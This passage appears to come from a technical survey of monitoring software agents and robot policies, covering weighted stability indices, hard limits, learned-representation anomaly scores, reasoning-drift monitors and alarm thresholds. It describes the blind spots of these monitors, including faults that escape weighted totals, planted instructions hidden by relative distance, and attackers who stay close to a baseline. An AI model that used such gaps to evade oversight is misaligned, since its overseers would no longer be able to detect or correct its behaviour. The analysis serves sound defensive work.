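One standard deviation of refusals therefore counts as much as two of calls. In the original units, one more refused request per 100 tasks counts as much as 8 more tool calls on every task. The people who agreed that refusals were "twice as important" may never have considered that trade-off, and some of them would probably reject it. The trade-off also changes with the baseline. If the standard deviation of calls rose from 4 to 6, then under the same weights one more refusal per 100 tasks would count as much as 12 more calls on every task.

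Designers often treat weights as measures of importance, but in a weighted sum they are rates of exchange, an inconsistency the OECD identifies as common. A good value on one axis can therefore offset a bad value on another. This is reasonable for costs, since a dollar saved on tokens can pay for a dollar's worth of tool calls. It is much harder to defend when one axis measures access to other people's records.

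A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, lets good scores offset bad ones less than an ordinary average does. On a scale where 1 is good, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.3. But the OECD points out that geometric weights still set how much of one score makes up for a loss in another, so for goals that must not offset each other it recommends methods that rule out offsetting.

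Compensation is strongest when the score on each axis has a fixed worst value. A sum of absolute z-scores has no upper limit, so a large enough deviation on one axis can push the total past any threshold. With bounded scores, an axis can change the total by at most its weight times the range of the score. If that is less than the distance between the normal total and the threshold, a failure on that axis alone cannot raise an alarm. A designer can check this quickly by setting one axis to its worst value, leaving the others at normal, and seeing whether the total crosses the threshold. Two recent indices for software agents fail this check.

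### The Agent Stability Index

The index in *Agent Drift* has four categories, each with three dimensions. The category weights are 0.30 for response consistency, 0.25 for tool use, 0.25 for coordination between agents and 0.20 for behavioural boundaries. Dimensions within a category count equally, so each has a weight of 0.10, 0.083 or 0.067, depending on its category. Each dimension is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The monitor computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and detects drift when the index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

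In the paper's tests of countermeasures, systems without a countermeasure started with an index of 0.94. If a dimension in the heaviest category falls from 1 to 0, the index drops by 0.10, to 0.84. So no single dimension can trigger an alarm from this starting point, however long it stays at zero.

One of the lowest-weighted dimensions is how often humans have to override or correct the agent. *Agent Drift* calls this "the ultimate drift indicator", but if its score fell to zero, the index would still be about 0.87. Even if a whole category fails, the index can stay just above the threshold. If all 12 dimensions start at 0.94 and the three for behavioural boundaries fall to zero, the index is 0.752.

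A collapse this complete would usually affect other dimensions too. For example, an agent that needs constant correction is probably also making unusual tool calls. The index is weakest for hazards like case D, where nearly everything except the harmful behaviour stays normal.

A geometric mean with the same weights and threshold would do better. The score would fall below 0.75 once a dimension in the heaviest category dropped below about 0.10, or one in the lightest category below about 0.03. This method would still miss a moderate fault on one dimension.

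The paper's results all come from simulation, so they cannot show whether the weights are good. Systems with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6 percent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 percent for those above 0.85, but the simulation's assumptions produced both the index and the failures. The categories also declined almost equally over 500 interactions, by 45 percent for the most resilient and 46 percent for the fastest-declining, so any other weights would have given nearly the same index by then.

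### RiskGate's Viability Index

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, present RiskGate, a framework that checks an agent's actions while it runs and can block them. Its Viability Index combines three constraints. For each, the monitor computes how much of the permitted deviation remains:

- *d* = (limit − current value)/limit

This distance is 1 when there is no deviation, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. The index confines each distance to the range from −1 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

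- index = 0.5*d*(safety) + 0.3*d*(fairness) + 0.2*d*(stability)

The safety distance is the larger of two KL divergences from baseline, one for recent transaction outcomes and one for recent tool calls. Fairness is the largest difference between the rate at which the system blocks any one group of customers and the rate for everyone else, with a limit of 25 percentage points. Stability concerns the component that learns RiskGate's thresholds.

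Marín and Chaudhary work through two invented scenarios. In the first, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to one account within 30 minutes. Each is below the $5,000 at which a second person has to approve, but together they would total $24,000. The index starts at 0.913 and hardly changes, because a few more transfers barely affect the distribution of tool calls. After four transfers the divergence is 0.002 bits, well below the limit of 0.085. A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer. The rule applies when at least three payments to one destination are each below the approval limit but together reach it. The third transfer already meets these conditions, and Marín and Chaudhary do not explain why the block comes only at the fifth, after the attacker has moved $19,200.

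The second scenario tests the weights more directly. A credit agent processes 500 applications, 12 percent of them from a minority group. At the start it blocks 12 percent of applicants in every group. Its block rate for the minority then rises steadily to 38 percent, while the rate for everyone else stays the same. These are the values if nobody intervenes, with the index at operation 481 calculated from the other figures:

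| Operation | Difference in block rates | Fairness distance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6 points | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 10.4 points | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 15.6 points | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 481 | 25.0 points | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 26.0 points | −0.04 | 0.63 |

The agent crosses the fairness limit near operation 481, but at operation 500 the index is still 0.63. The paper's guide to reading the index describes any value above zero as healthy. The index stays high because the agent's scores on the other two constraints are almost perfect, and together those constraints have more than twice the weight of fairness.

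RiskGate also forecasts when the index will reach zero by fitting a straight line to its last 50 values. At operation 300 it forecasts 1,219 more operations, although the agent will cross the fairness limit after 181. Marín and Chaudhary call this error conservative. They argue that the index cannot reach zero until at least one constraint has crossed its limit, so if the trend is linear, the forecast is never earlier than the first crossing.

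The inequality is correct, but it gives an upper limit on the time remaining, and a safety monitor needs a lower limit. The upper limit is an optimistic estimate, so a monitor that relies on it acts too late. Elsewhere, the paper uses "conservative" in its usual sense of overestimating risk and accepting some false alarms, so a conservative forecast would be too early.

In this scenario, the index can never reach zero, which is the event RiskGate forecasts. If the other two constraints keep their values from operation 50 and fairness falls to −1, the lowest value the formula allows, the index levels off at 0.35. That is also too high to set off RiskGate's own alarm on the index, which requires a value below 0.3. By the same calculation, a complete failure of stability would leave the index at 0.55, so only safety can trigger this alarm on its own.

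The weights within the stability value cause a similar problem. The value is a weighted sum of two z-scores, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a limit of 3, which Marín and Chaudhary interpret as roughly three standard deviations. If the two z-scores are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.72, so the limit is about 4.2 standard deviations from normal. If only one z-score moves, it has to reach 5 (if its weight is 0.6) or 7.5 (if its weight is 0.4) to hit the limit.

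Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the index responds slowly when a single constraint deteriorates, but RiskGate does not depend on the index. RiskGate also classifies the agent's overall state by the worst constraint, which would put the credit agent out of bounds at operation 481. In the scenario, RiskGate tightens its controls earlier, at operation 300, because of a separate target for the difference in block rates. Marín and Chaudhary also suggest forecasting each constraint separately, which correctly gives 181 operations with their figures. In both scenarios, a check outside the index prevents further harm. The scenarios only apply the paper's formulas to assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary leave measured tests to later work.

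### Limits that other axes cannot offset

The worst-axis rule is the simplest way to stop good values from offsetting bad ones. It takes the lowest of the three distances as the result, so the credit agent's result at operation 500 is −0.04 instead of 0.63. Like the largest z-score, however, this rule ignores the other axes.

A designer can instead keep the total and add hard limits on individual axes. Hospitals in Britain do this with the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. Nurses record breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and give each 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. A patient receiving extra oxygen gets 2 more points. A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent response, and 7 or more triggers an emergency one.

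No single vital sign can reach 5 points, so a total alone would have the same flaw as the Agent Stability Index. A patient with a systolic blood pressure of 85 and otherwise normal readings scores only 3 in total. NEWS2 therefore also calls for an urgent review by a ward clinician when any one sign scores 3, whatever the total.

In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) propose a governance design for AI agents in banks. They advise against reducing different kinds of risk to one score in which low risk of one kind can offset high risk of another. They suggest a profile with ten dimensions, including autonomy, security risk and whether the agent's actions are reversible. Four factors act as hard gates that low risk elsewhere should not offset: access to payments, effects on customers in regulated services, exposure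 to security threats and the right to take irreversible actions.

Most of the ten dimensions describe what an agent is able to do, not how its behaviour has changed. The profile is therefore better suited to deciding which deviations need a hard limit than to detecting them. A refund agent with access to payments would need strict limits on payment behaviour even if all its other dimensions were low. Software that restricts an agent automatically also needs a rule that gives a decision for every combination of values in the profile, and ten dimensions with just two levels each have 1,024 combinations. The hard gates supply part of that rule, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues allow a dashboard to summarise some of the rest.

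### Why keep a total at all

Separate limits on each measurement miss problems made up of many small deviations. A patient with a pulse of 100, 22 breaths a minute, a temperature of 38.5°C and a blood oxygen level of 95 percent scores 1, 2, 1 and 1. None of these scores is extreme, but the total of 5 triggers an urgent response.

The Agent Stability Index would also work well in a case like this. If all 12 dimensions fell from 0.94 to 0.74, the index would be 0.74 and would raise an alarm if it stayed there, although no dimension had collapsed. *Agent Drift* gives the example of an agent that distributes work among three other agents. It begins to favour some of them, its database queries become less suitable and its handovers become slower. Each change is small and easy to miss when tested separately, but together they could noticeably reduce performance.

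Dawes reports a study of 27 people in relationships in which the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated at 0.40 with how happy they said they were. Neither rate alone had a significant correlation. The combined score works by letting frequent lovemaking offset frequent arguments.

A simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues shows that separate checks can all pass while the overall result is bad. In it, 200 components decide on credit applications, and each treats applicants with the same risk score equally. People with short credit histories receive less certain estimates, and the components gradually penalise uncertainty more. The difference in approval rates between them and other applicants grows from 5 to 41 percentage points without any component failing its own check. When a monitor tracks the overall difference and restricts the components that contribute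 most, the difference stays at 5.2 points, close to the chosen limit of 5. The simulated monitor could measure the difference directly and without delay, which a bank could not count on. It also measured one outcome across many components and did not add up deviations on different axes, so the simulation is better evidence for monitoring the whole system than for any particular weighted total.

For the refund agent, the shop can combine the two approaches by using the squared Mahalanobis distance as the total and adding a hard limit of 5 refused requests per 100 tasks, three standard deviations above the mean. If refusals followed a normal distribution, the hard limit would add at most one false alarm in about 740 readings. The total restricts the agent in case B, where no axis is extreme. Case C exceeds both limits, and the hard limit would still restrict the agent there if the shop later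 added axes and had to raise the limit on the total.

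## Measuring deviation in a learned representation

In case D, the refund agent sent every refund to one account, and its monitor detected nothing because nobody had thought of an axis for where the money went. With a neural network, a monitor can measure deviation without anyone naming the axes first. The network can turn a camera image, a planned movement or a page of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the content. The monitor collects these vectors while the system works normally, then measures how far each new vector lies from them.

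The rest of the loop stays the same, with a baseline, a distance and a threshold. But nobody decided what each number in the learned vector should measure, and usually nobody can tell what it does measure.

### Distance, reconstruction and prediction

In 2018, Kimin Lee and co-authors applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as cats and dogs. The method works like this:

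1. Run the training images through the network and record its internal vector for each one.
2. Compute the average vector of each class, and one covariance matrix that all classes share.
3. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each class average and keep the smallest.
4. Flag the image if this distance exceeds a threshold.

One weakness is that features which have nothing to do with the classes can dominate the distance. Jie Ren and co-authors proposed a correction in 2021. They also compute the distance to the average of all the training data, ignoring classes, and subtract it:

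- relative distance = *D*²(nearest class) − *D*²(all training data)

Suppose the refund agent also handles exchanges, as often as refunds, and a network represents each customer message by two numbers, one for task and one for style. The task number averages 3 for refunds and −3 for exchanges, while the style number averages 0 for both. Within each kind of request, the two numbers are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Across all messages, the task number has a variance of 10, because its averages for refunds and exchanges are far apart.

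| Message | Task, style | *D*², nearest class | *D*², all data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund request | 3, 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Refund request in an odd style | 3, 5 | 25 | 25.9 | −0.9 |
| Neither a refund nor an exchange | 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The plain distance ranks the oddly written refund request as by far the strangest message, while the relative distance ranks it as ordinary and flags the message that fits neither task. This is an improvement if the style is harmless, but if the odd style comes from instructions an attacker planted in the message, the relative distance removes the only sign of them.

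Long vectors also make the dilution problem worse. With 50 independent axes, a shift of four standard deviations on one of them was detectable in 21 percent of readings at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With 274 axes, the length of the observation vector in one of the robot tasks below, the figure is about 5 percent. A learned representation therefore has to make faults move the vector much further than ordinary variation does. Whether it does so depends on the network's training, and only tests can show it.

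Another way to measure deviation is by reconstruction error, which Daehyung Park, Yuuna Hoshi and Charles Kemp used in a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. Their network, a kind of autoencoder, compresses the robot's sensor readings into a short vector and then rebuilds the readings from it. A network trained only on normal feeding should rebuild normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the real and rebuilt readings serves as the residual. The method misses a fault if the network is flexible enough to rebuild the abnormal readings well too.

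A monitor can also use a network to predict what will happen next, then compare the prediction with the outcome. *FARM* (2026) lists prediction error among the signals that earlier robot monitors used. It trains a small add-on of 33,985 parameters to recognise failures directly from the internal state of a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also builds on a world model. Its detector scores a short window of recent observations and actions, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

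### Detecting failures without examples of failure

Most of the recent evidence on these methods comes from robot arms controlled by a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Engineers cannot easily name the axes along which to measure such a robot's deviation, because a task like folding a towel can go wrong in too many ways.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. The paper compares nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The simulated tests had up to 2,000 runs per setting and the real ones up to 50.

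Their best score uses a network that learns to convert normal observations into standard Gaussian noise. An abnormal observation should produce unusually large values, so the score is the sum of the squared values. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance in a space where the network has made the axes independent.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that pass without an alarm. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. A monitor at 75 percent might detect three in four failures and interrupt one in four successful runs. These averages overstate the performance an operator could expect, because the operator would have to choose a score beforehand.

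Alarm times varied a lot. A successful run of the nut task took 151 steps on average. STAC, an existing method that checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, raised its alarms at step 352 on average, long after a successful run would have ended. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with one that varies during a run, the average fell to step 119. STAC also needs to sample 256 plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the noise-based score.

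The results on the real robot were worst when the scene changed. In one test the towel started crumpled beside a blue spatula, which the robot had never seen, and in another the cleaning towel was green instead of white or grey. The robot still succeeded in 52 to 76 percent of 50 runs, depending on the task and policy. But when the threshold came only from runs in the familiar scene, most of the scores did worse, and in some settings nearly every successful run caused a false alarm. Thresholds based on 17 to 20 successful runs in the changed scene helped, but an operator can collect those runs only after the change.

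Xu and colleagues point out that successful runs in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, so some of them may have deserved an alarm. Even so, a monitor that flags almost every run after a change of towel colour does not help the operator decide which runs to stop. Raising the camera by 10 centimetres in simulation did not cause the same problem. *RAFAIL* (2026) explains that the underlying weakness of such monitors is that they signal deviation or uncertainty, so a harmless change in the scene can trigger an alert while a small but serious mistake in handling an object goes unnoticed.

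### Learning from failures, and unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a detector on both successful and failed runs. It monitors vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, so a single model can attempt many tasks. The detector is a small network that converts the model's internal vector into one failure score, adding less than a millisecond per step.

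The real-robot test used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Each of five different splits left three randomly chosen tasks out of the training data. The results below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
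|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Distance to nearest stored vectors | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Noise-based score from FAIL-Detect | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

SAFE adapted the three other detectors to also use failures, by subtracting a score based on failed runs from one based on successful runs. In simulation, the adapted detectors did about as well as SAFE on familiar tasks. On new tasks with the real robot, the Mahalanobis distance and the noise-based score were close to chance, and SAFE was not much better. A robot that can attempt any task described to it will often be given new tasks, and it fails most on those.

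New tasks can also raise the false-alarm rate. SAFE sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which should keep false alarms below a chosen rate as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs. Runs on new tasks may not resemble them, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen rate in three of five benchmarks. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to address this problem by training and calibrating for changes in images and instructions.

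With one model in simulation, SAFE also flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first step. At that point the robot has hardly done anything that could deviate from normal, so the detector is probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. This could justify closer supervision from the start, but it does not show that the detector can detect when a run begins to go wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get a low detection time by flagging every run immediately, or by flagging only a few. Detection times therefore mean little without the detection and false-alarm rates.

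Run length could also distort the results in one of SAFE's test environments. The simulator stops a successful run as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time is up, so a detector that only counted the seconds would score perfectly. SAFE cuts all runs of a task to the same length for this comparison, and readers of results from similar tests should check for such a correction.

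Later work reports somewhat better figures, though on different tests. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) measures a policy's uncertainty and reaches an accuracy of 0.79 on nine simulated tasks that the policy had not trained on, using a threshold set from 20 runs per task. Its average detection time was 47 percent of the maximum run length, which may be early enough when a robot is folding a towel but too late when it drops a glass in the first few seconds.

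### Combining signals

If two signals respond to different failures, a monitor can raise an alarm when either is high or only when both are. Suppose each signal detects 80 percent of failures and gives false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, and the two are independent. Raising an alarm when either is high detects 96 percent of failures, with false alarms in nearly 10 percent of successful runs. Requiring both detects 64 percent of failures, with false alarms in 0.25 percent of successful runs. Real signals tend to rise together, which makes the difference between the two rules smaller.

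*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) requires two signals to predict that a robot will fail. One signal measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. A network is trained to copy the output of another network, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. It copies poorly on unfamiliar observations, so the size of its error is used as the score. The other signal samples many possible plans for the same moment and measures how widely they scatter. Römer and colleagues argue that neither signal is enough by itself, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene and its plans may scatter briefly even in a successful run. Across five simulated and real environments, they report higher accuracy and earlier detection than the existing methods they tested.

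*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the either-or rule. One signal is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's internal vector from its training data. The other is the disagreement between successive plans. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out only the first part and then plans again, so the two plans overlap. A large, persistent disagreement in the overlap suggests that the robot is in trouble. The distance can react immediately, but the disagreement needs smoothing because a robot sometimes has good reason to change its plan.

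The team tested six real tasks with about 80 runs per policy. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve for three of the tasks. The area is high when a detector finds most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

| Task | Policy | Feature distance | Plan disagreement | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Blocks | π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
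| Drawer | X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups | π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The combination beats both parts in two of the six rows and falls between them in the other four. On these three tasks, plan disagreement alone does slightly better on average than the combination. Seligmann and colleagues conclude from all their tests that only the combination does well on nearly every task. That is a good reason to combine signals when nobody can predict which failures will occur, but an operator who knows the task may do better with one well-chosen signal.

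*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a detector for erratic movement with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress. The vision-language model covers cases where the robot moves smoothly and confidently but does the wrong thing, which a check on plan disagreement would miss. The paper acknowledges that raising an alarm when either detector fires may produce more false alarms, and that its two categories may not cover every failure.

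### Distance from approved reasoning

For software agents, the vector usually comes from text. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose monitoring the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. They give the example of an agent that still approves 73 percent of credit applications but has started to do so for different reasons, a change that a monitor of approval rates would not detect.

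Their method has five steps:

1. Collect the agent's written reasoning on a range of test tasks, at least 500 examples for the riskiest agents, and have people confirm that at least a tenth of them are acceptable.
2. Turn each example into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. Average these vectors. The result, the centroid, is the baseline, which Narayanan and Nagaraj call the "Golden Path".
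4. Average the vectors of the agent's latest 100 pieces of reasoning.
5. Compute the cosine distance between the two averages, *D* = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

A distance above the threshold triggers a human review. A distance above 1.5 times the threshold, or a review that stays open too long, takes the agent out of service and blocks every other agent that depends on its output. The baseline is fixed, so slow drift cannot move it.

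Random variation in both averages keeps the distance above zero even when nothing has changed. With 500 approved examples and 100 recent ones, the variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Estimating normal variation by comparing two halves of the approved examples gives too small a figure, 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a threshold set this way flagged unchanged high-risk agents about 90 percent of the time. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 instead brings false alarms down to the intended rate.

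With this correction, all ten unchanged agents in the simulation stayed below the threshold, and all seven agents with artificial drift exceeded it by a factor of at least 3.3. But the vectors were random numbers rather than embeddings of reasoning written by a language model. The simulation therefore shows that the arithmetic works when drift is large. It does not show whether dangerous reasoning lies far from approved reasoning in a real embedding.

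Averaging also hides rare events. For the riskiest agents, the threshold is about 0.021 and the normal distance about 0.016. These figures imply that a single piece of normal reasoning lies roughly 0.48 from the centroid, so only the average of many pieces can be compared with such a small threshold. If one of the last 100 pieces pointed in a completely unrelated direction, the distance would hardly change. About 8 such pieces would trigger a review and about 14 would take the agent out of service, provided that they differed from one another as much as normal pieces do. For example, a refund agent that steals from one customer in 50 would not trigger a review.

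Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and that an attacker who knows the baseline could stay close to it. The baseline also becomes invalid whenever the provider updates the language model, so they require the agent to stop until somebody has built a new one.

CT Toolkit's *Divergence Engine* also uses cosine distance but compares each response with the text of the agent's core commitments. It takes no action below 0.15, uses a second language model to judge the response at 0.30 or above, and blocks the response immediately at 0.80 or above. The documentation describes a distance of zero as perfect alignment and gives no test results.

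This comparison confuses topic with compliance. Suppose one commitment is "never reveal another customer's address". A reply that reveals another customer's address has more in common with that sentence than a reply that says a refund for a garden chair is on its way, so the harmless reply could get the higher score. The second model might correct the mistake, but it is called only when the score is high enough.

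*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes the Intent Drift Score to detect when a long conversation gradually departs from what the user wanted, even though each reply looks reasonable. The score, which combines signals about meaning, structure and timing, had a correlation of more than 0.82 with human ratings and detected drift earlier than measures of word overlap did. This is encouraging evidence that a learned measure can follow human judgement, but the score measures drift from the user's intent, so an agent that readily helps a user do something harmful has not drifted. The score is also designed to move in only one direction as the conversation gets longer, which makes it better suited to deciding when to restrict an agent than when to restore its autonomy.

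### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

The refund agent can approve the same refund because the order meets the shop's policy or because the customer's message contains a phrase that an attacker has found to work. The output is identical in both cases, and the tool calls, tokens and refused requests might be too. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, proposed looking inside the model to detect such differences in the reason for an output, an idea called mechanistic anomaly detection.

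The method starts from cases in which people trust the model's outputs. Researchers try to explain those outputs in terms of the model's internal computation. When the model handles a new case, the monitor checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output. If not, it flags the output, even if the output looks normal. People would not need to understand the explanation or to have seen that kind of failure before.

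Explaining why a model acted is more ambitious than measuring a distance in its learned representation. A model can issue a refund for the usual reason when a message is unfamiliar, or for a new reason when the message looks ordinary. Nobody can yet produce such explanations for a large language model, so experiments use statistical measures of its internal vectors instead. With these measures, it is again hard to tell an unusual reason from an unusual topic.

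In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this approach on models trained to behave differently under certain conditions. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may already be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

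The negative part of this result matters most for a monitor that restricts autonomy, because an operator cannot choose the detector that works for a hidden behaviour without knowing what the behaviour is. Researchers could also check the answers for these models because they had put the quirks there themselves, whereas nobody would have known answers to check against for a real agent.

### Alarms that nobody can explain

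With a learned representation, the designer does not have to list every way a towel can slip, and the system can respond to failures that nobody listed. Xu and colleagues found that their score often jumped when something visibly went wrong, such as a nut slipping out of the gripper. They also found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

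When an alarm comes without such a visible event, the operator has little evidence of what caused it. The methods for splitting a Mahalanobis distance among its axes still work, but they would show only that, for example, the 212th number contributed most. With named axes, the operator of the refund agent could at least check the refused requests.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) breaks a policy's internal vector into features that people can label, then monitors those features. On two sets of simulated tasks, a monitor of the raw vector raised alarms sooner than the feature monitor, but 29 to 38 percent of its alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7 to 21 percent for the feature monitor. Such an early alarm could have predicted the failure, or it could have been a false alarm in a run that later failed for another reason.

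On a real robot, the named features gave an AUC of 0.84 and false alarms in 13 percent of successful runs. The 95 percent interval for the AUC is very wide, from 0.64 to 1.00, because the test had only about 20 runs. Only 8 of those were successful, so the 13 percent would be one false alarm.

*RAFAIL* restores some structure in a different way, by representing the relationships that matter to the task, such as the position of the gripper relative to the object, and measuring deviation separately for each. It also estimates how important each relationship is at the current stage of the task, so a new spatula lying beside the towel should count for little. Like choosing named axes, this requires deciding what matters before measuring deviation, but here the judgement comes from a vision-language model.

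For the refund agent, a learned distance on customer messages could reveal a new kind of request or attack that the three named axes miss. It would also react to a new product line, customers who write in Spanish, or a seasonal rise in complaints about late parcels. Such distances handled changed scenes and new tasks on robots badly, so the shop should use one to select cases for people to read, but should not let it restrict the agent by itself.

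It would probably not solve case D either. Two payment records that differ only in the account number are almost the same text, so a general-purpose embedding would give them nearly the same vector. The shop would still need the separate count of refunds per account.

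## Setting the threshold

The shop restricts its refund agent when the squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds 11.3. This threshold corresponds to one false alarm in 100 readings, a conventional rate that doesn't account for how much a false alarm or a missed fault would harm the shop. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. No threshold avoids both errors as long as some normal readings are farther from expected behaviour than some faulty ones.

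### Costs and the best threshold

The best compromise depends on *p*, the share of checks at which a real fault is present, on the cost *F* of a false alarm and on the cost *M* of a miss:

- expected cost per check = (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × *F* + *p* × miss rate × *M*

Suppose that a reading implies a probability *q* of a real fault. Restricting the agent costs (1 − *q*)*F* on average, and leaving it alone costs *qM*. The two are equal at

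- *q* = *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The threshold with the lowest expected loss is therefore the score at which the probability of a fault reaches this value. This holds if a higher score always means a higher probability of a fault and correct decisions cause no loss.

Suppose an unnecessary interruption costs the shop $5 in staff time, a missed fault costs $500, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a fault. The shop should then restrict the agent when the probability of a fault exceeds 5/505, or about 1 percent. To turn this into a threshold, the shop needs to know how scores behave in both conditions. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises their average from 0 to *d*, the best threshold is

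- *t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)*F*/(*pM*))/*d*

For *d* = 4, this gives 3.15. The table compares it with other thresholds.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Faults missed | Expected cost per 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 2% | $1,150 |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 5% | $520 |
| 3.00 | 0.13% | 16% | $150 |
| 3.15 | 0.08% | 20% | $140 |
| 4.00 | 0.003% | 50% | $250 |
| No monitor | 0% | 100% | $500 |

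The two costs and the base rate are guesses, but a tenfold error in any one of them moves the optimal threshold by only about 0.58. A threshold of 3 costs almost the same as the optimum, while a threshold of 2.33 costs slightly more than having no monitor.

### Why most alarms are false

A threshold of 2.33 detects 95 percent of faults with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but only about one alarm in 106 is real. On average, 10,000 checks contain one real fault and 9,999 normal readings, which produce 0.95 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

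With one check a minute, 10,000 checks take almost exactly a week. The operator gets about 14 false alarms a day and one real fault a week. At the shop's prices, responding to every alarm costs $500 a week and prevents $475 in losses.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every fault, only one alarm in 101 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise the share of real alarms to about 38 percent, although with these scores it would also lower detection to 61 percent.

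A monitor can look excellent in a test where half the runs contain a fault, yet give mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where faults are rarer. To judge how likely an alarm is to be real, an operator needs to know the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates and estimate how common faults are.

### Limits for a known baseline

The chi-square limits used so far assume that the readings follow a normal distribution and that the monitor has the correct averages, spreads and correlations. For three axes, the limit rises from 11.3 to 16.3 if the shop accepts only one false alarm in 1,000 readings, and to 21.1 for one in 10,000. Case B, at 40, exceeds all three limits, while case C, at 16.0, exceeds only the lowest. Cutting false alarms from 14 a day to 1.4 would therefore lose the alarm on case C, unless the shop kept the separate hard limit of 5 refusals.

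Real measurements often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. The *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, is a common model for such data. Under this model, limits at three standard deviations produce a false alarm about once in 85 readings, compared with once in 370 under a normal distribution. An operator can avoid assuming a distribution by setting the threshold at a percentile of recorded scores, but estimating a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 this way takes well over 10,000 readings from normal operation.

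### Limits for a small baseline

A new agent has a short record, so the averages and correlations in its baseline are only estimates. Errors in them make normal readings look abnormal, because the Mahalanobis distance exaggerates deviations in any direction where the baseline happened to vary too little. Hotelling's limit allows for this. In the form given by PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart*, a page of statistical software documentation, the limit for *k* axes and *n* baseline observations is

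- limit = *k*(*n* + 1)(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − *k*)) × *F* quantile with *k* and *n* − *k* degrees of freedom

Here *F* is a standard statistical distribution, not the cost of a false alarm. With 12 axes and 20 observations, the first factor is 29.9 and the 99 percent quantile is 5.67, so the limit is about 170. If the baseline were known perfectly, the limit would be 26.

| Baseline observations | 99 percent limit for 12 axes |
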